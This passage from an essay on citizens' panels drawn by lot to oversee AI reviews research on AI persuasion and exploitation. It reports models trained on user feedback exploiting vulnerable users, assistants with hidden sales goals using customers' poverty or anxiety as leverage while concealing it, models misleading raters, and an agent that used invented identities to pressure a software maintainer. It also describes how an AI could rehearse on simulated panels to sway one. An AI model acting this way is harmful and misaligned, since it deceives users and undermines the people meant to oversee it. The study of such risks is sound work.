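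To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice setting more like the therapy one in three steps. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was alone enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. Adding notes that described some users as vulnerable had a small and unreliable effect. After the third step, which removed differences in writing style between the two groups of users, the results came close to those for therapy.

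Researchers infer that larger models are better at heeding explicit signs that someone is vulnerable, and also better at exploiting subtle ones. In one example, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asked, in a tone that invited agreement, whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot responded enthusiastically. A cautious new parent who had heard that smoking relieves stress got advice about other ways to relax. The chatbot had no notes on which user wanted approval.

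In the therapy setting, 7-billion-parameter chatbots with safety training showed little or no exploitation, while two models of that size without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chatbots. The training method also mattered. Eshuijs and colleagues used a method that compares several replies to the same message, so it can reinforce only what the model already says fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated conversations out of 160, which gave a rare harmful reply more chance to enter the training data.

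A developer would have trouble telling beforehand for which models this protection would fail. Three models of the same family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no exploitation at the start of therapy training, yet the smallest of them ended up worse than two much smaller models. Of seven existing safety tests, only the sycophancy test was much use for prediction, and only where the chatbot had to guess what the user wanted to hear. All these models are small and old by current standards, and the users who rewarded them were simulated.

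Eshuijs and colleagues also point to work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that learned to cheat on training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. More varied safety training reduced the wider misbehavior. So did "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed there, so that it doesn't learn a general habit of breaking rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not test whether either remedy stops models from singling out vulnerable users.

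### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

Commercial assistants sometimes single people out without further training when the company running them gives them a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They asked each model which of two options it would recommend, then instructed it to steer the customer to the other.

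In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight could choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

To separate exploitation from ordinary selling, Jiang and colleagues paired each such message with a copy in which the customer said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. In nine open models, a sales goal increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation as leverage, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when money was tight than when it wasn't. For customers who said they felt very anxious, the increase was 6.7 points larger than for those who said the opposite. Twelve of the 15 models used at least one of these two weaknesses, usually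 with an argument to match, such as telling anxious customers that the option would bring relief or telling customers short of money that it was a saving or an investment.

The results differed sharply between companies' newest models. Google's latest Gemini model had extra rises of 19.4 points for anxiety and 21.6 for money. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to use money as leverage when money was tight, and its GPT-6.1-sol followed the sales goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Companies can evidently train models that don't do this, at least when the test is this direct.

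Outsiders had trouble spotting the hidden goal. When the assistant was also told to conceal it, two human readers judged correctly in 56% and 66% of 50 cases whether a push came from such a goal, against about 50% for guessing. Software trained on openly stated goals did little better. Training it on several ways of hiding the goal helped a good deal, but to do this an auditor must guess roughly how companies will hide their goals. Readers could more easily tell that a reply used the customer's situation, so a panel reading the transcripts might see that something was wrong without being able to say who was responsible.

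Jiang and colleagues recorded what assistants wrote, but not whether customers followed the advice. In an earlier experiment, Sabour and colleagues (2026) gave advisers built on GPT-4o a hidden objective, and the odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. People still rated the advisers as helpful. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study with 10,101 participants, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds.

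### Whether it helps to know the person

If a message written for one person works much better than a message written for everyone, a persuader loses a lot by not knowing who will be on the panel. Experiments have produced conflicting estimates of how much better a tailored message works.

Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and politics. With those facts, GPT-4 had about 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant towards its side. Without them, it did about as well as a human. In studies with 1,788 people in total, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages an AI had matched to people's personalities or values worked better than generic ones.

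Larger studies of political messages have found much less benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested messages written by GPT-4 on 8,587 people. Generic messages shifted opinion by 6.2 points and tailored ones by 4.8, a difference that chance could explain.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, then tried three ways of tailoring conversations, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people:

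- They gave the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons the person had written for it.
- They trained the model on conversations labelled with people's opinions, reasons, and nine facts such as age and party.
- They used the same information to train a second model, which picked the most promising of several replies.

Tailoring never added more than one percentage point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Instructing a model to fill its replies with facts and evidence did more, raising the shift in agreement from about 8.3 points to 10.6. Using a larger model or training for persuasiveness also added more than tailoring did.

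The studies may disagree partly because they use different comparisons. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), the large studies find that tailoring adds little to strong generic messages, so it could still improve on weak ones. Salvi and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with human opponents, who may have been less able to use the facts they were given. The larger studies are the better guide to what a capable model could gain from tailoring, because its alternative would presumably be its best generic message.

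More recent work also suggests that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers 18,978 conversations, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did. Coached human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and length. The Athenian water-clock set this kind of limit, and an organiser could set a similar one on what an AI submits to a panel.

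Two gaps in this evidence make it risky to conclude that personal knowledge hardly matters. The large studies gave the model people's opinions and demographic facts, not the private troubles that Jiang's assistants used, and a person's debts may be more useful to a persuader than their age. The studies also mostly measured opinions, whereas a panel member casts a vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and learning new facts was associated with changing one's opinion but not with signing. The best way to change a panel member's opinion may therefore not be the best way to change their vote.

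### What a small gain means for the late draw

A persuader who knows who is on the panel can put all its effort into 101 people instead of a million, and can write a message for each of them. Drawing the panel after the AI has acted removes both advantages, but how much this hinders the persuader depends on how much they would have helped.

The first advantage is small when each conversation costs a few cents. The second can be worked out from the bus example, where a generic conversation with every resident left support at about 50% a month later, so a panel drawn late would approve half the time. The table shows what the AI could achieve with a known panel if tailoring added one, five or ten points to support.

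| Extra effect of tailoring | Chance of approval, known panel | Chance of approval, late draw | Reduction due to the late draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 58% | 50% | 8 points |
| 5 points | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| 10 points | 98% | 50% | 48 points |

If the largest studies are right, the first row is closest to the truth, and the late draw does little against an AI that can already talk to everyone. The draw does more against a persuader with few staff or a small audience, who could hold long talks with 101 people but can't reach a million. The table leaves out that kind of concentrated effort. It also overstates the benefit of the late draw if the AI already knows the residents well, because the AI can tailor messages to all of them before the draw.

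Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can learn to work on particular people. In one experiment described in *Tailored to you* (2026), giving an AI access to past chats made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, although it did not improve their emotional health. Someone who thinks of the bus-planning AI as a friend may go easy on it, whether the city draws the panel before or after the AI acts.

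These studies cover only persuasion through words. Someone who knows the names on a panel can also offer its members money, do them favours or threaten them, and these methods work less well on a whole city. Drawing the panel late is therefore easier to justify as a protection against bribery and intimidation than against argument. An AI that can only talk may gain little from knowing the names, but one that can also send payments or act on people's accounts could gain much more.

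### An agent and a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent put pressure on a real person whose approval it needed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge. One agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. The maintainer refused.

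Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, which gave the agent open internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, though it sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when it could. AISI does not know to what extent the agent thought the situation was fictional. The incident shows that a current model can find and work on a particular decision-maker, but not how often one would do so in ordinary use.

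A late draw would have helped only partly. If the project had picked a reviewer at random from a large group after the code arrived, the agent couldn't have studied that person in advance. But much of the pressure came while the code was awaiting a decision. The project would also have had to keep the agent from finding out who was picked or contacting them, as sequestration does for a jury. That would be hard with volunteers who discuss code in public, but much easier with a panel that meets for a weekend.

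### What a model can guess about a panel not yet drawn

A model that knows nothing about its individual judges can still learn what works on most of them. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to exploit than users because the model usually has no information about the rater, so it can learn only tricks that succeed on average across all raters. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which models did learn such tricks. Training on human ratings led the models to mislead raters into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

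A trick can also work on average by making judges less attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that systems trained on approvals from tired reviewers may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it would apply to a panel of strangers as much as to a standing board.

Both training experiments used language models as stand-ins for users, and an AI could also use them as stand-ins for a panel. If the organisers publish their quotas for groups such as women, pensioners and people without a degree, the AI could simulate a few hundred panels that fit, try ten explanations of the bus routes on them and submit the one that wins most often. How well this would work depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble people. Eshuijs and colleagues found low agreement when they checked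 their simulated ratings against a second model.

Rehearsing on simulated panels works best for appeals to the typical member. The AI could also look for people who are unusually easy to persuade. Suppose 2% of the city's million residents are as easily led as the gullible users in the therapy setting, and the AI can recognise them from their daily chats. About 11,000 of these 20,000 people would otherwise reject the routes. Persuading all of them would raise support from 45% to 46.1%, and the chance of approval from 16% to about 22%. Drawing the panel late doesn't prevent this, because the influence is broad. But the gain is small, since a trick that works on 2% of people changes few votes on a panel of 101. The same trick would decide the rating if a gullible user were the only judge.

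Contact with the panel would let the AI adapt to its actual members rather than to a typical member. Williams and colleagues point out that raters who talk with a model themselves reveal information that it could use to adapt to them, and in Eshuijs's experiments larger models could do this from writing style alone. A panel that questioned the AI would reveal such information even if nobody had told the AI the members' names. The organisers could instead have an official collect the questions, reword them neutrally and pass them on together, but the members would then be unable to press the AI on an evasive answer.

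## Citizens' panels proposed for directing AI

Since at least 2023, academics, charities, companies and politicians have proposed letting randomly chosen citizens direct AI, and several panels have met. Nearly all of these schemes ask the panel for general advice, so their organisers draw the members before a particular system has done anything, or without regard to what it has done.

### Panels that advise on the rules

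Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early proposal in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*. They want a global assembly, commissioned by the United Nations, to agree on the limits of AI and write a bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then turn these into policies for their areas. All the assemblies would meet before the systems they regulate act.

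DemocracyNext, a non-profit organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, also argues that panels chosen by lot should shape how AI is developed and used. It sees the time that deliberation takes as an advantage, because this might slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. But it says it has no active project on the subject.

In June 2026 a committee of the Irish parliament recommended a citizens' assembly on how the country should deal with AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report urging the British government to set up a permanent assembly. Its members would usually be chosen before an AI acted, unless the organisers replaced them often.

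One panel met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 random addresses. A survey drew 734 responses, and 177 people were willing to attend. A weighted lottery picked 40, who agreed on 20 proposals over two weekends, including a federal AI office and a label for work made by humans. They did not judge any particular AI's conduct. One proposal suggested using audits or citizens' assemblies to check how well the authorities carry out AI strategies, though such a panel would judge officials rather than an AI.

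In the same month, Meta and several other companies consulted 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were happy to leave repetitive, low-risk tasks to agents but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. This forum, too, was about how agents in general should behave.

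A jury of 20 Brussels residents considered an AI that would decide who gets electricity during a shortage. Pop Stefanija and Heyman explain in *Deliberating the algorithmic future* that the system was imaginary, so the jury could discuss only what such an AI ought to do.

### Choosing who rates an AI's answers

Developers who train an AI on human ratings often build a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people prefer, and then train the AI to score well with it. They have often found the raters through online work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

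*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes using methods developed for citizens' assemblies to choose raters who represent everyone the AI will affect. Alternatively, the people affected could elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. The aim is to form a group that resembles the population, not to protect its members from influence.

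Raters judge answers that the model has already given, so a developer could draw the raters by lot afterwards. But the developer then replaces them with a reward model and can keep training the AI against it indefinitely. The effect is similar to a standing panel whose tastes never change. Drawing new raters would help only if the developer also updated the reward model with their judgments.

### Panels that meet automatically

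The Democracy Levels framework of Ovadya and colleagues grades schemes by how much power an organisation gives up. At level 2, the organisation must carry out the panel's decision unless it uses a veto procedure set out beforehand. At level 4, it commits to calling a panel with binding powers whenever a stated condition arises, such as the planned release of a new model. That panel would meet after the model's training but before its release.

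Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment with public principles at about level 1, because the company decided how to use the results. The experiment could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set the criteria for merging, accepting and rejecting principles beforehand.

A panel at any level of power can be drawn before or after the AI acts. But a level 4 commitment would suit a later draw well if it were triggered by an AI completing a certain kind of act, such as redesigning a bus network. Neither the AI nor its operator could then avoid an unwelcome verdict by never asking for one.

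### Whether anyone draws the panel afterwards

A short search found no developer or government that draws a panel of citizens by lot after an AI has acted, though it could have missed a small or local scheme.

The closest existing practice is at the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. According to the Board's published timeline, five members join a panel only after the company has made its final decision, someone has referred the case, and a committee has selected it. The panel's decision is binding.

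These five come from a standing board, however. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), members are publicly named and serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The panel also presents its decision to the whole board for ratification. Anyone who wanted to influence the outcome could therefore start trying to sway board members years before a case arose. The board also judges a company's decisions, and Ovadya and colleagues note that it was not meant to be democratically representative.

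### What a lottery protects against

There is a case for using a lottery despite the lack of examples. Bagg argues that random selection blocks three ways wealthy and powerful people gain influence over public officials.

- They can get friendly people chosen, by putting pressure on whoever makes the appointments or by influencing elections. A lottery gives them nobody to lobby.
- They can put pressure on officials who want a career, for instance with the prospect of a lucrative job in the industry they regulate. People who serve for a few days and then go back to their own lives are much less exposed to this. Someone could still bribe or threaten them, but Bagg thinks cash and threats are far easier to police than hints about a future job.
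- They can benefit from the blind spots of the political class, whose members tend to trust expert opinion and see issues in party terms. Bagg accepts that these habits are often useful, but ordinary people are more likely to notice a problem when the experts are wrong.

All three concerns apply to AI. A developer that appointed its own panel could choose people who already liked the company. Specialists on a permanent board might hope to work for the developer one day and might share its views about which risks matter.

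None of these advantages requires a late draw. But Bagg's main proposal, the citizen oversight jury, would usually involve one, because the jury would review a ruling that officials had already made. An outside group could appeal against the ruling, or the review could start automatically, for example when a defence contract exceeded a certain value. The jury might have the power to overturn the ruling or only to order a further investigation. This is closer to a late draw than any of the AI schemes above, although Bagg is concerned with officials and does not rely on when the jury is drawn.

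### Why Bagg limits juries to narrow questions

Bagg would not let randomly chosen citizens write laws. A legislature has to weigh many policies against one another, and he thinks even the most gifted people would need years of training to do this independently. In that time they would form factions and start political careers, which would expose them to the pressures the lottery was meant to remove.

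Shorter terms would make panel members more dependent on the staff who explain the issues. Giving each panel a single topic would shorten the training, but someone would still have to decide which topics came first and how to divide the money among them. Bagg expects those decisions to be made out of public view.

Bagg would ask a jury to decide, yes or no, whether a ruling had favoured a private interest over a defined public one. The standard of judgment would be fixed in advance, and each side would have an advocate. People can be sure that bribing an auctioneer is against the public interest even if they don't know which way of auctioning radio frequencies would raise the most money. Bagg thinks a jury could learn enough in days to decide such a question. The advocates would supply most of the information, and the jurors would know which side each advocate represented.

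In the bus example, the panel voted on whether it approved of the new routes. That question is closer to legislation than to the oversight Bagg recommends, because a good answer depends on what else the city could do with its money. A question suited to his kind of jury would be whether the AI had broken a rule, such as one requiring every district to keep a night bus.

A narrow question should also make broad influence over residents less useful to the AI. Residents who have come to like the AI may approve of its routes for that reason, but their opinion of it doesn't change whether a night bus still runs. The drawback of a narrow question is that the AI could obey every rule and still produce a bad network.

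### Organisers and expert staff

Critics of sortition warn that the people who run a panel may end up controlling it, and Bagg has the same worry about legislatures chosen by lot.

The Swiss assembly shows how hard this is to judge from outside. The AI centre that organised it also hosted and partly funded it, and one of the centre's professors gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day. By the end, members viewed AI more favourably. In one proposal, they called for long-term research funding and named the centre's own university as an example of a recipient.

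None of this proves manipulation. People who spend four days learning about a technology may well come to like it more, whoever teaches them. Another association designed and ran the discussions, and members gave the centre an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But members might not have noticed a one-sided account, so their ratings are weak evidence of balance.

There are two main ways to reduce the danger. Landemore and colleagues would have different groups design, govern and organise the process, with former assembly members helping to run it. Bagg would have openly partisan advocates provide the information. If a panel is judging an AI, somebody must therefore have the money and access to records needed to argue against the AI. Otherwise the panel would hear little besides the developer's well-prepared defence.

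### Lasting groups and temporary panels

Some political scientists have a more basic objection. They argue that people form their political views as members of lasting groups, such as parties, unions and churches, and that democracy depends on these groups continuing to deal with one another. Groups that lose accept the result because they may win next time. Strangers who meet on a panel for a weekend have no such continuing relationship, and they can't commit anyone else to a compromise.

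The American system for allocating donated kidneys is one of their examples. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate about its algorithm, but had to make room for patients and donor families with different ideas of fairness. They took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. David G. Robinson, who wrote a book about the process, describes how the participants formed a community around the problem.

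This is a strong argument against leaving an AI's goals to a temporary panel, and the late draw makes the problem worse because it is meant to prevent the familiarity that lasting groups depend on. But the argument is weaker against a panel that only gives a verdict, since trial juries are also temporary and are not expected to replace political parties.

Associations and panels drawn by lot can also work together. A passengers' association could negotiate the standards for the bus network, bring a complaint when the AI seemed to break them, and argue the case before a panel. Afterwards, it could check that the city carried out the verdict.

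### No guidance before the act

An AI that will answer to a panel drawn after it acts gets no instructions from that panel while it is working, so it can only guess what the members will want, as the auditors in the accountability research did.

The best reply is to use two panels, one to set standards before the AI starts work and another, drawn afterwards, to judge whether it met them. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, recommends a similar division for assemblies on AI. The assemblies would state society's values and how much risk it accepts, and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Experts would diagnose technical failures, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share.

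The standards themselves would need protection. The panel that wrote them would be drawn before the AI did anything under them, so an AI already in use could try to influence that panel. But the standards would be public, so people could see whether they favoured the AI.

Earlier verdicts can also provide guidance. The Oversight Board lists a case's value as a precedent among the possible reasons to select it, and a city could publish each panel's reasons so that the developer could train the AI on them.

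### Acts that cannot be undone

A panel drawn after an AI has acted cannot reverse some decisions, such as a city's demolition of a bus station on the AI's advice. In such cases, the panel can only act as a deterrent, and only if a bad verdict has consequences that matter to the AI or its operator.

Where possible, the city could divide the work into steps. After each step, it would draw a new panel to judge what the AI had done and decide whether the AI could continue, then disband the panel. Each panel would still be drawn after the AI had acted. If the act can't be divided, the panel could judge the plan before anyone carried it out. Participants in Meta's forum were more open to agents acting independently with safeguards such as final approval.

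Frequent approval makes a good plan more likely to fail, because a panel can reject it by chance at any step. The table is for panels of 101 people who vote according to their existing opinions, as in the bus example.

| Support in the city | Chance of passing one panel | Chance of passing five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 0.01% |
| 55% | 84% | 43% |
| 60% | 98% | 90% |

Requiring approval from each of five panels would almost certainly stop an unpopular plan, but it would also stop a plan with 55% support more often than not. Bagg thinks the most serious objection to his own juries is a related one, that any extra body with a veto can block reform. It therefore seems sensible to require repeated approval only for steps that would be hard to reverse.

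Emergencies leave no time to convene a panel. Xiyue suggests that an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them.

### Little time to learn

Members of a new panel may know nothing about the system they are judging. The Swiss assembly spent most of its first day on introductions and basic information and heard more experts on the second day. It did not have to examine any system's records.

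Bagg's narrow question is the best answer to this, though it won't make every case simple. A panel could easily check whether an AI kept a night bus in each district, but it might need weeks to find out whether the AI misled the officials who approved its plan.

Organisers could instead draw the panel from people who already understand the subject, just as some reformers propose choosing supreme court judges by lottery from among senior judges. This would save time but make the pool much smaller. In a pool of 2,000 known specialists, each would have about a 1 in 20 chance of joining a panel of 101, so they would be far easier to target than the city's residents. The specialists might also share the blind spots that Bagg hopes ordinary people will avoid.

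### Panels that disagree

Two honest panels of 101 can disagree by chance, as in the bus example, and the AI's developer would then have contradictory verdicts on the same behaviour. If 45% of the city approves of a plan, two panels of 401 would disagree only about 4% of the time. But if opinion is evenly divided, two panels will disagree half the time, however large they are.

More than two options cause another problem. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank options A, B and C. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. The winner is then a matter of how the votes are counted:

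- A wins if the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its votes go to those voters' next choices.
- B wins if the narrowest of the three majorities, the one for A over B, is ignored.
- C wins if each option gets two points for a first place and one for a second.

The voters' opinions are the same in all three cases, so whoever picks the counting rule after seeing the rankings can pick the winner. Organisers should fix the rule before the AI acts, or ask a yes-or-no question, for which a simple majority is enough. To keep later panels consistent, they could also require more than a bare majority to depart from an earlier verdict on the same question.

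### An AI that is still running

The AI may go on working while the panel judges what it did earlier. It could change the routes again before the verdict, or talk to panel members. A juror might well ask a chatbot about the case between sessions. In the Swiss survey, 70% of respondents had used ChatGPT or a similar assistant in the past year, and the assembly's members went home for almost two weeks between their weekends. The organisers of the Brussels jury deliberately left at least two weeks between sessions so that jurors could reflect and read, according to FARI's *A citizen jury for socially acceptable AI systems*.

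The city can deal with the first problem by freezing the AI's powers until the panel decides. The buses would keep running to the existing timetable, but the AI could not change routes or receive updates. Freezing updates would also ensure that the verdict applied to the system still in use.

Contact between the AI and the panel's members is harder to prevent. Venice shut its electors in, and the Swiss assembly did without AI during its deliberations, but neither method suits volunteers who go home for a fortnight between sessions. A developer also cannot easily switch off a chatbot with millions of users for the sake of a 101-member panel. Organisers could ask members not to use it until they have voted, which is reasonable for a weekend but hard to enforce for longer. This is another reason to keep the question narrow enough for the panel to settle in one sitting.
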